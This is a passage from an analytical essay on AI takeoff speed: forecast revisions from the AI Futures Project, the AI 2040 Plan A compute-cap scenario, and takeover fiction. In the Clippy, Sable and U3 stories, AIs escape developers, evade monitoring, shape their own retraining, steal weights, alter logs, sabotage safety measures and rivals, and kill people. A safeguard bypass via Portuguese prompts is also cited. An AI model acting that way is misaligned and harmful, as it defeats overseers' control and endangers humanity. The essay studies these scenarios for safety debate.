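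Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although he felt intuitively that an automated coder was no more than five years away. He still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, spread over another year or two. He gave a 9 per cent chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6 per cent chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050.

The forecasters' own views therefore changed less than their model did. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. By the end of the year, their medians for an automated coder were about one and a half to two and a half years later. The automated coder is the easier milestone, so their timelines lengthened by somewhat more than that.

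### Whether better taste can sustain an explosion

Once AI does all the coding, further coding improvements help less and less, because the company runs out of chips for experiments. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on research taste. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, AIs match the research taste of the median AI company researcher by about May 2030, when AI also makes coding about ten times as fast.

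If research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates even without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

The project measures the balance by comparing the time that successive doublings of the research speedup take. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, it would take 1.2 times as long if only taste improved. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times as fast, would then take

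4 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 13 months

under the old assumption, and

4 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1) ÷ (1.2 − 1) ≈ 104 months,

or nearly nine years, under the new one. Takeoff in the full model is faster than the second figure implies, because compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

Most of this change comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The forecasters derived the new estimate from how quickly AIs had moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on various other measures. Unlike the old estimate, the new one is based on data, but it assumes that taste will improve much as those skills did.

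The forecasters were still very unsure. In 38 per cent of their simulations, successive doublings get faster. They do so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17 per cent of all simulations, and in about 35 per cent of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The second figure is higher partly because the forecasters assumed that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste probably will too. In the model, early automation therefore tends to come with a faster takeoff.

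Kokotajlo was not convinced of this link. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if automation came late, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. Lifland's forecast of takeoff was also somewhat faster than the model's. The model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 43 per cent chance that it would follow within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and AI companies with plenty of labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

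### The April 2026 update

Three months later, both forecasters moved their forecasts most of the way back. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the early 2032 date was already slightly earlier than his December figure. Their medians for an AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

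The main reason was that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters had expected. METR had published a revised set of tasks, on which the time horizon was growing faster than on the old set, and the newest models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters shortened their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80 per cent success rate. He made the change because he was very impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was a judgment about what the measurements mean, which METR's data could not have settled.

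A rough calculation shows how much each change contributed. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median was about four years away. If the horizon doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, those four years shrink to

48 × 4 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 35 months,

which leads to late 2028. Cutting the required horizon to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months, and leads to mid-2028. The actual model is more complicated, but the measured trend seems to account for about two-thirds of the change and his new view of the threshold for the rest.

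The forecasters gave some weight to three other pieces of evidence. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Researchers they respected at AI companies still predicted automated research even sooner than they did. And by the forecasters' own grading, events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication, so at 65 per cent of that speed it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028.

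In December Kokotajlo had expected the fast trend to slow, because he thought companies had achieved it by greatly expanding reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so at the same pace. The new models did not show this slowdown. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive without relying on the horizon trend, and its forecasts were slightly earlier again.

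### AI 2040 without an agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A* starts from a world in which AI companies keep racing. They fully automate AI research in 2030 and reach superintelligence later that year. This last part of takeoff took about four months in *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project chose 2030 partly because it needed a single date to write a concrete story. It expects companies to succeed in building AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. Kokotajlo's own median for full automation of AI research was earlier, at the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

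The plan's authors do not think people would keep control in such a race. They expect the winning company to have only a small lead over its rivals and to be unwilling to slow down alone. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain is months ahead, which gives it time to replace Agent-4 in the more hopeful ending. If several companies are close together, several superhuman AIs might exist at once. Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, is about that situation.

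In *AI 2040*, automated research can lead to a takeover by people as well as by AIs. It argues that even a company that solved the technical problem would create a danger, because for some months a tiny group of people, or one person, would control the world's only superintelligences, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world.

### Automated research under a cap

Plan A begins with an agreement between the United States and China in 2029. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade-press article, summarizes the scenario's main stages.

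| Period | Limit on AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No new models for a time; existing ones stay in use | The United States and China make the deal; by 2030 most countries belong to a consortium |
| 2030–2035 | The level of top human experts | AI takes over about 85 per cent of labour, and the economy grows by about 100 per cent a year |
| 2035–2039 | The same | Researchers develop reliable ways to train honest AIs and check that they are safe |
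| From 2040 | Governments relax the limit once they have evidence of safety | AIs check the next generation, and superintelligence arrives |

The cap allows AI that matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task, including AI research, so the systems of the early 2030s could replace a company's whole research staff. Without restrictions, companies would use such systems to build superintelligence within a year, but Plan A requires them to stop at the cap for about a decade.

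Several measures are meant to make that possible. Companies have to open all their AI research to outsiders, so that governments can monitor it and enforce the limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no one has a secret lead to protect. The AI Futures Project also describes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a reference to the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

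Governments can also slow research by limiting the chips available for it. *AI 2040* guesses that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would take 6 times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. *AI 2027* assumed a much smaller effect on human researchers, who would still work at 40 per cent of their normal speed after the same cut. One likely reason for the difference is that automated researchers run on chips, so a shortage reduces their number as well as their experiments.

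A tenfold cut would delay superintelligence until 2040 only if the intelligence explosion would otherwise have lasted well over a year. The rest of the delay has to come from companies obeying the cap, and governments have to be able to detect any that do not.

When the cap is lifted under Plan A, AIs help to build the systems that follow, so the superintelligence of 2040 is still a successor model, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The important difference is time. OpenBrain went from shutting down Agent-4 to superintelligence in about six months, while researchers in *AI 2040* have ten years to study AIs of roughly constant ability before they rely on them to check something smarter. The AIs of 2039 could make the next step much safer than people could alone if they are honest, but if they only seem honest, the plan fails in the same way as the faster one.

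### Could research go on in secret?

Many reactions to the plan concern politics. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that in the scenario, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares this to a fairy tale. These doubts do not refute a recommendation, but the authors' predictions about the deal's effects depend on how fast research could go under the restrictions.

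One worry is that a secret project could find a much more efficient way to build AI and reach superintelligence with few chips. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked how the authors' model of covert projects accounted for a rush to develop a brain-like design. The reply was that such sudden jumps rarely happen with far less than the largest amounts of compute, and that they would become a greater worry only if Plan A increased the effort going into them.

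Plan A seems to give some reasons for that effort to increase. A covert project could read every published result. It might also have AIs as good as the best human researchers, which nobody had during the years when such jumps were rare. The reply is therefore more convincing about the first year of the deal than about the tenth. It would be stronger if most algorithmic progress required large experiments, which inspectors could detect more easily. One commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that about 90 per cent of it does, but gave no evidence.

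A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement complains more broadly that the plan does nothing to stop or slow research itself. The plan's limits on chips would slow research, but the scenario still lets people look for better algorithms while forbidding them to build more capable systems. The two may be hard to separate, because a method that makes today's AI cheaper often makes a more powerful one possible.

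This would matter most if the deal broke down. By 2035 the economy would have been doubling about once a year, and the world could have far more chips than in 2030, along with several years of unused algorithmic improvements. Kokotajlo's December 2025 remark about accumulated compute applies here. An intelligence explosion that started in 2036 might be much faster than the one the deal had prevented, although more companies would be close to the frontier and alignment research would be further along.

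### Back to 2027

The people who had chosen the plan's dates soon considered them late. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

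| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (newer definition) | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (newer definition) | 2027 | 2027 |

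The biggest reason was a report by METR on research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if this is right, the speedup from AI is about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

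The December 2025 model had moved the forecast later mainly by assuming smaller speedups before full automation. The new estimate is more direct evidence about that assumption than the horizon trend. However, it covers only one company and has a wide range, and a speedup of 1.3 would support a much smaller revision. The forecasters published quickly because the subject was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

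Others drew weaker conclusions from the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and thought that forecasters who changed their minds so sharply should have done so months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejected such forecasts more generally, because he found that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the METR trend implies.

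If the November forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would come roughly two years after AI can replace human AI researchers. Lifland and his colleagues responded by calling for AI companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development immediately, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

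## Short takeover stories: one system improves quickly

In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, companies deliberately automate AI research, and their AIs become dangerous over months of work that the companies fund. Other authors have written shorter stories about a single AI that improves quickly. In two of the best known, the AI escapes while people are still doing its developer's research, and grows on computers the developer does not control.

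### Gwern's Clippy

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022 to help readers imagine an extremely fast takeoff that involves only effects AI researchers already knew about.

The story begins with a routine experiment at a company called MoogleBook. A reviewer wants error bars in a researcher's paper, so he starts another run of a program called HQU one evening and goes out. He has kept the run below 50,000 petaflop-days because a larger one would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. A petaflop-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second.

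People still do MoogleBook's research, choosing the experiments and writing the papers, although the company uses some models to tune others. HQU automates one part of a researcher's job, the design of learning algorithms. It randomly combines basic operations such as matrix multiplication, tests the resulting programs in simulated games, and gives more computing power to those that score best. Through this blind search, it reinvents neural networks and the usual method of training them, and then goes further, without anything like Cotra's AI scientist.

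During the night the search makes a lucky find. Gwern suggests several possibilities, such as a one-line change or a design abandoned 30 years earlier, without choosing one. At three in the morning HQU acquires the concept of itself as an agent in the world. Researchers had expected this only from models at least 100 times larger than their largest. HQU has read about Clippy, a fictional AI that takes over the world, and notices that Clippy's situation matches its own. It also works out that an AI controlling its own reward would get far more reward than any task could give it. It then breaks into a badly written website and copies itself onto the computer hosting it.

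| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First night | HQU escapes and comes to think of itself as Clippy |
| Friday and Saturday | Clippy exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends the proceeds on cloud computing |
| Sunday | With over 100 times its earlier compute, it finds a flaw in Linux and takes over about a billion devices, which raises the factor to over 10,000 |
| Monday | It trains in simulations, searches research papers for ideas and destroys a government supercomputer that has detected it |
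| Tuesday | It starts training a much larger successor |
| Thursday | The successor, Clippy2, is ready just as people shut down much of the internet |
| Within a month | Clippy2 wipes out humanity |

Clippy2 matches the best human minds at almost everything. The original Clippy was weaker, but it had already taken over a billion devices and destroyed its most capable opponent.

That opponent, LevAIthan, loses because people are part of it. It consists of many models, each less capable than a person, which exchange messages in readable language. People sometimes stand in for a model to block hidden messages. LevAIthan detects the danger on Monday but takes much of the day to prepare a warning, and its managers then run it again to make sure. Clippy attacks with hijacked drones before they finish. This delay, an example of Amdahl's law, makes the safest AI in the story too slow to help.

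### Compute first, then algorithms

Most of Clippy's early growth comes from computing power that it buys or steals. It uses this mainly to search through possible plans, because computers with slow connections between them are bad at training a new model. Gwern allows for diminishing returns. Ten times the compute adds about 200 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which raises a 50 per cent chance of winning to about 75 per cent. A hundred times the compute would raise it to about 91 per cent.

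After a week Clippy has used about 100,000 times as much compute as HQU. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices. Clippy can spare half a billion devices for research, so seven days give

(500,000,000 × 7) ÷ (4,096 × 8) ≈ 107,000.

Clippy doesn't take over the devices until Sunday, and counting five days would give about 76,000, but the difference hardly matters. Clippy uses about a thousand times as much compute as the largest training runs people had done. Gwern assumes that the compute for such runs normally doubles every 18 months, so a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would take 15 years. Clippy reaches that increase in a week, about 780 times as fast.

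The Clippy story is the only one of the three with a speedup that a reader can calculate this way. That speedup measures only how quickly Clippy gets more compute, so it is not a progress multiplier.

By Tuesday, Clippy has done more research than all of humanity on how models improve with size, and it has found a method that finishes decades of training in days. If this means 20 years of training in two days, the method is about 3,650 times as efficient, a gain of roughly 3.6 orders of magnitude. At the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year that Aschenbrenner estimated from past data, people would have needed about seven years to achieve it. But the savings are this large only for very large models, and Clippy had more than 10,000 times its original compute when it found the method. The story doesn't show how fast Clippy's research would have gone without the extra hardware.

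The plot depends heavily on this method. On Sunday Clippy rejects training a new model from scratch because its computers are too poorly connected. On Tuesday it trains one anyway, on a network that includes ordinary smartphones. Gwern says only that the method requires more resources at the start and is worthwhile at large scale. He concedes that with ordinary training, people would have shut the network down long before Clippy2 was ready.

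### Sable takes over before it rewrites itself

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Three of its chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has just finished training. Sable has long-term memory, reasons in neuralese and performs better the more chips it runs on at once, which the book calls parallel scaling. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems.

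Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to learn and to improve the way it thinks. After an hour its thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring tools no longer reliably recognise thoughts about escape. Sable also knows that Galvanic's engineers will train it further the next day and strengthen whatever thoughts seemed to help with the problems. While it works out some of the answers, it therefore keeps repeating the thoughts it wants its later versions to have, which influences what the training teaches.

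In the book, Sable thinks in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it produces over a trillion of them that night. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think that much if each vector were worth one English word. Like the lines of code in Anthropic's report, this figure measures output, not how much faster AI research goes. The study guide mentions only one rate of technical improvement before superintelligence. During a later epidemic, researchers take no more than a week to halve the time that Sable's smaller version needs to design a cure for each patient.

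A few days after the test, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies begin to coordinate, steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and set up a central copy on 2,000 chips that nobody monitors. Sable then tries to make itself smarter but runs into its own alignment problem, because ordinary training would change its goals and it is not yet intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them.

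Sable makes progress in two ways without solving this problem. When Galvanic prepares a smaller public model, Sable-mini, Sable breaks in and replaces the smaller model's weights with ones it has chosen. Later it builds a biomedical specialist that is smarter than Sable in that one field but too limited to do anything except follow orders.

Sable carries out most of its takeover in this state. For two months, copies of Sable-mini quietly earn or steal money and recruit people. After another three months, Sable's main concern becomes rival AI projects, and it starts to sabotage them. Its specialist then designs a virus that causes what feels like a mild cold, followed by cancer a month later. People give every AI chip in the world to Sable-mini so that it can design individual cures, and AI takes over the work of those who die. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead.

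In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable doesn't understand its own workings well enough to rewrite itself until three years after it leaves Galvanic's laboratory. It then improves itself repeatedly, becomes a superintelligence and spends about a week developing molecular factories. Later versions of these factories may double in number every hour. By this time, a shrinking human population and robots run by Sable maintain the world's infrastructure together. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible.

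Clippy does not share Sable's difficulty in passing on its goals to a new model. It trains Clippy2 from scratch in two days, and Gwern does not consider whether Clippy2 might have different goals. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* does face this problem and overcomes it in about two months, but it has its company's resources. Much of the difference between Clippy's week and Sable's three years comes from how hard each author thinks it is for an AI to pass on its goals.

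### Objections to Sable's speed

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, said that parallel scaling "feels like a deus ex machina". He objected that it replaces a world in which many AIs improve gradually over years with one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a breakthrough is likely, they should defend that view, since it is their main disagreement with more moderate researchers. Otherwise, he saw no good reason to put it in the story.

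In an online supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they were aiming for an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight from the test to superintelligence. They find that version entirely plausible but thought readers would not.

They also had storytelling reasons for the set-up. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that they made Galvanic fairly cautious to give Sable a challenge. According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a later escape by a smarter AI would have been less realistic and harder to write.

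Their answer about speed concerns the years after Sable's escape, while Alexander's complaint is mainly about the night of the test. AI in Context, which retold the story in a 40-minute video, comes closer to answering him. In the video, Sable reasons in words instead of neuralese, runs as many separate copies instead of using parallel scaling, and trains its own weights. AI in Context made some of these changes to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. The video relies on fewer new inventions than the book, but its Sable modifies itself much more directly.

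In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, Collier objected that the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff but gives it only two sentences in the introduction. If AI improves continuously, she argued, people will have more than one chance to learn how to control it. A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion, and that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept one out of the story until Sable controls the planet. The researcher added that even gradual progress would lead to an AI capable of taking over, and that people could not recover from failing to control that AI.

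Collier then conceded that her wording had been too extreme. She still thought the story needed a radical break with earlier AI, because overnight Sable gains both a desire to escape and the ability to do it. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied that earlier AIs in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Galvanic's engineers had introduced neuralese before the test. The commenter also thought real models had improved through several large advances at once, for example between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

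Collier asked why people could not use what they had learned from earlier models to contain Sable, if it only does more of what those models did. The book's answer is that a safeguard trained on one way of thinking can fail on another. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and users later found that asking for forbidden material in Portuguese helped them get around the training.

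The MIRI researcher is right about the order of events, since the intelligence explosion comes last. But Collier's revised objection still applies to the opening, in which the new model needs only an hour of thinking to get past safeguards that had worked on every earlier model. The Portuguese example shows that safeguards can fail this way, but it gives little reason to expect all of them to fail so quickly, before anyone at the company notices.

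The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, expects a more limited explosion even after AI automates all AI research. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gave a best guess of three to five years of progress in one year, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger explosion. He thought this estimate might largely explain why he was more optimistic than some other researchers. Sable's story is hard to test against his estimate because Sable gains control of the world without first speeding up AI research.

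### Clymer's U3

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI improves rapidly and also automates its developer's research. This summary is based on a published abstract labelled as AI-generated, not on the story itself.

The story begins in early 2025 with models that can operate computers. A company uses self-improvement loops to train a far more powerful successor, U3, which rapidly automates the company's research and development. People worry about its goals and its unreadable thoughts, but commercial and international competition keeps the project going. U3 pretends to cooperate, becomes superintelligent and secretly gains control of the company's computer systems. It sabotages safety measures and spreads to rival countries and independent networks. It then uses false intelligence to start a war between major powers and releases biological weapons.

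The abstract says the events take about two years but gives no figure for how much U3 speeds up research. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project named the story as an example of an alternative scenario good enough for its $2,500 prize.

### Improvement inside and outside a company

U3 gains power by doing the company's research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. An AI in this position has the company's chips, code and experimental results, and may have permission to train its own successor. But people can also watch it work, see research accelerating over several months, and decide to slow down, though competition may make them unwilling.

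Clippy and Sable have to find their own resources. Sable's central copy starts on 2,000 chips, 1 per cent of the number Galvanic gave it for the test. This shortage is one reason its three-year delay is easier to believe than Clippy's week. Clippy avoids the same shortage only by finding a single flaw that gives it a billion devices.

An AI that improves outside the company also leaves different warning signs. Galvanic could have measured its progress multiplier after the test and found nothing unusual, because its own research would not have sped up. It could have discovered Sable's escape only by noticing that eight terabytes had left its network, or that Sable had altered the logs after replacing Sable-mini. MoogleBook has alarms for stolen models, but they don't go off when HQU copies out 50 terabytes, because the company's researchers no longer consider that a lot of data.

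## Gradual disempowerment and other slow accounts

In slower accounts, people give up power one decision at a time, because an AI does some job better or more cheaply than a person. No AI has to plot against anyone or, like Clippy and Sable, take power from people who are trying to keep it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that this gradual loss of power could end as badly as a sudden takeover. They later turned the paper into a position paper for ICML, a large machine learning conference.

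Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that dependence matters more. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on, so none of these systems can neglect people altogether. The paper calls this implicit alignment, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

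If AI can do the work, dependence on human workers ends. People's deliberate control also weakens, since a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with AI. People might eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

### How the economy could stop serving people

About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Most people earn the money they spend by doing useful work, and companies compete for that money by making things people want.

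Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know when arithmetic would help. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to learn both to do a task and to recognize when it is useful, and to learn any new task that displaced workers turn to.

Companies would adopt such AI even if their owners had doubts, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to competitors that did not. Training a human expert takes years, while running another copy of an AI takes only computing power. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety laws for human workers, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Students and employers might stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which would make people less competitive before the AI arrived.

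Wages may be a poor early warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before it has automated all of them.

People without wages buy less, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. AIs may also choose investments, suppliers and staff. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. Most of the output might be computing infrastructure for purposes no human understands. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some necessities are too expensive or no longer on sale.

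Competition between companies makes the early steps easy to believe. It is less certain that low wages would lead to low influence, because people could own the AI companies and spend the profits on themselves. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough, and cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Because the entrepreneurs were also people, the example shows that owners can lose out to faster-growing rivals but doesn't settle whether humanity as a whole could.

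### Why governments and culture might not help

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem instead of solving it. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. Rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, need this less and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and citizens lived on government payments, citizens would depend on the state much more than the state depended on them.

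A government's reliance on human police and soldiers is another check that could disappear. They sometimes refuse orders, and even a dictator has to keep them loyal. Automated security forces would remove that limit, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they had any effect.

Rentier states are useful evidence, but they do not show what would happen in an established democracy if its income stopped depending on its citizens' work. Those citizens would still be able to vote for a time, and could use their votes to protect their position.

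In culture, an ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out because it lost the people who spread it. AIs that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, mostly harmless precedent in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, which became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

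Trouble in one area can spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby against limits on AI and influence public opinion, and the resulting policies make them richer. The tobacco industry did much the same for decades.

### AI research in the background

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, growth rates or progress multiplier, and they never discuss AIs that improve themselves or design their successors. Their remarks on the speed of progress are scattered through the paper:

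- AI might advance without sudden jumps in ability, and people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance".
- AI development may outpace regulators' ability to adapt.
- Developers can copy, retrain and update AIs far faster than people can learn new skills.
- Companies that expect automation will spend less on training people and more on developing AI, which brings automation closer.
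- Governments compete with one another in AI research and development.
- AIs may eventually do much of the economy's innovation as well as its labour, and they could speed up biomedical research.
- AI could make culture change faster, so that people have less time to learn to resist harmful ideas.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slow AI progress would be enough to disempower people, which leaves open whether progress will be fast and whether AI research will be automated. In one respect the argument even assumes automated research, because it considers machines that can perform "the full range of human cognitive tasks", which include AI research. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider how the pace of events would change once AIs could do that research.

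Without an estimate of that pace, readers cannot tell whether people would have five years or fifty to respond. Many of the paper's remedies are slow, including international agreements and basic research into how a civilisation of people and AIs could keep serving people.

The paper also says little about how AI companies themselves depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues mention research as a field where a similar argument would apply, and want measures of human influence over it, but do not develop the idea. The argument extends easily to AI companies. Human researchers can object to a dangerous project, resign or warn the public, and a company that needs them has to consider this. A company that had automated its research would have much less to fear, like a government with an automated army. Toner and colleagues' point that people control less of AI research when they do less of it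 describes gradual disempowerment inside a single company.

### Critch's production web

Almost four years earlier, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories about competing companies that automate themselves beyond human control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), he called the result a production web.

In the first story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and technology companies sell "management assistants" based on it. The software analyzes a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities begin trading with one another, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost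 anything.

One of the companies then develops an engineering assistant, which writes software and can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most companies in the web. The engineering assistant automates some AI research by improving another AI, but this is only one part of a wider automation of business, whereas in *AI 2027* a single company's research drives everything else.

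The companies sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them. Even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only keeping it happy. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend too much on the companies to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

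In a second version, engineers automate their own jobs before managers do, and the ending is the same. Critch argues from this that the order of events hardly matters. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where it makes little difference who is in front. If one walker stops, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Competition could similarly keep automation going whichever company or AI took the next step, so fixing or shutting down one AI would not stop it.

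It is less clear why companies whose AIs did what the owners wanted would let those owners die. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters, trained to produce good business results. This sounds like ordinary misalignment spread over many AIs. People could still lose much of their control to obedient AIs. Suppose a board tells its company's AI to consult the board less often, because meetings slow the company down and its rivals have stopped holding them. Every board might prefer that all the companies slowed down, but any company that did so alone would fall behind. Extinction is harder to explain this way, because obedient AIs would notice that their owners were running out of water and would have good reason to negotiate with one another.

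### The same process in two years

Critch also wrote a fast version, in which a company releases free software for building "decentralized autonomous organizations" (DAOs). These are automated businesses that find deals online and take a share of the profits.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The company releases the software |
| Day 60 | Dozens of DAOs are in business |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can predict and influence human institutions very reliably; many also start their own AI research |
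| Days 90–120 | The DAOs' research programmes design most of the machines they later have built |
| Day 150 | DAOs do business with almost every major company |
| Months 6–12 | DAOs build free homes and give some homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition |
| Year 2 | Three DAOs start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories |

Each new factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none of them ran out, the number would grow sixfold every day, and one factory would become

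6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million

in ten days.

Automated AI research matters much more here than in the slow versions, because the DAOs use it to design their machines and become better at bargaining. The three leading DAOs divide the planet among themselves to avoid a conflict, so no single AI takes over.

Critch takes no position on how quickly this could happen. He wants to show that the same competition can operate at either speed. The fast version is less convincing on this point, because its DAOs also manipulate the news and send armed drones to heads of state. By then they look much like the scheming AIs of other takeover stories, although there are more of them.

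### A slow history with dates

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) gives dates for a slow course of events. Alexander named L Rudolf L as a predecessor in *Introducing AI 2027*, but *A History of the Future* and *AI 2027* differ sharply on what happens after AI learns to do AI research.

In L Rudolf L's scenario, AI contributes to research early. In 2025 Anthropic keeps its largest new model for internal use, mainly to produce training data for smaller models, and starts testing how well it can do AI research. Late in 2026 many people in Silicon Valley say that a new OpenAI model is AGI, but it is still unreliable and weak at planning long tasks. By the end of 2027 AI companies openly say that their strategy is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs develop better AIs.

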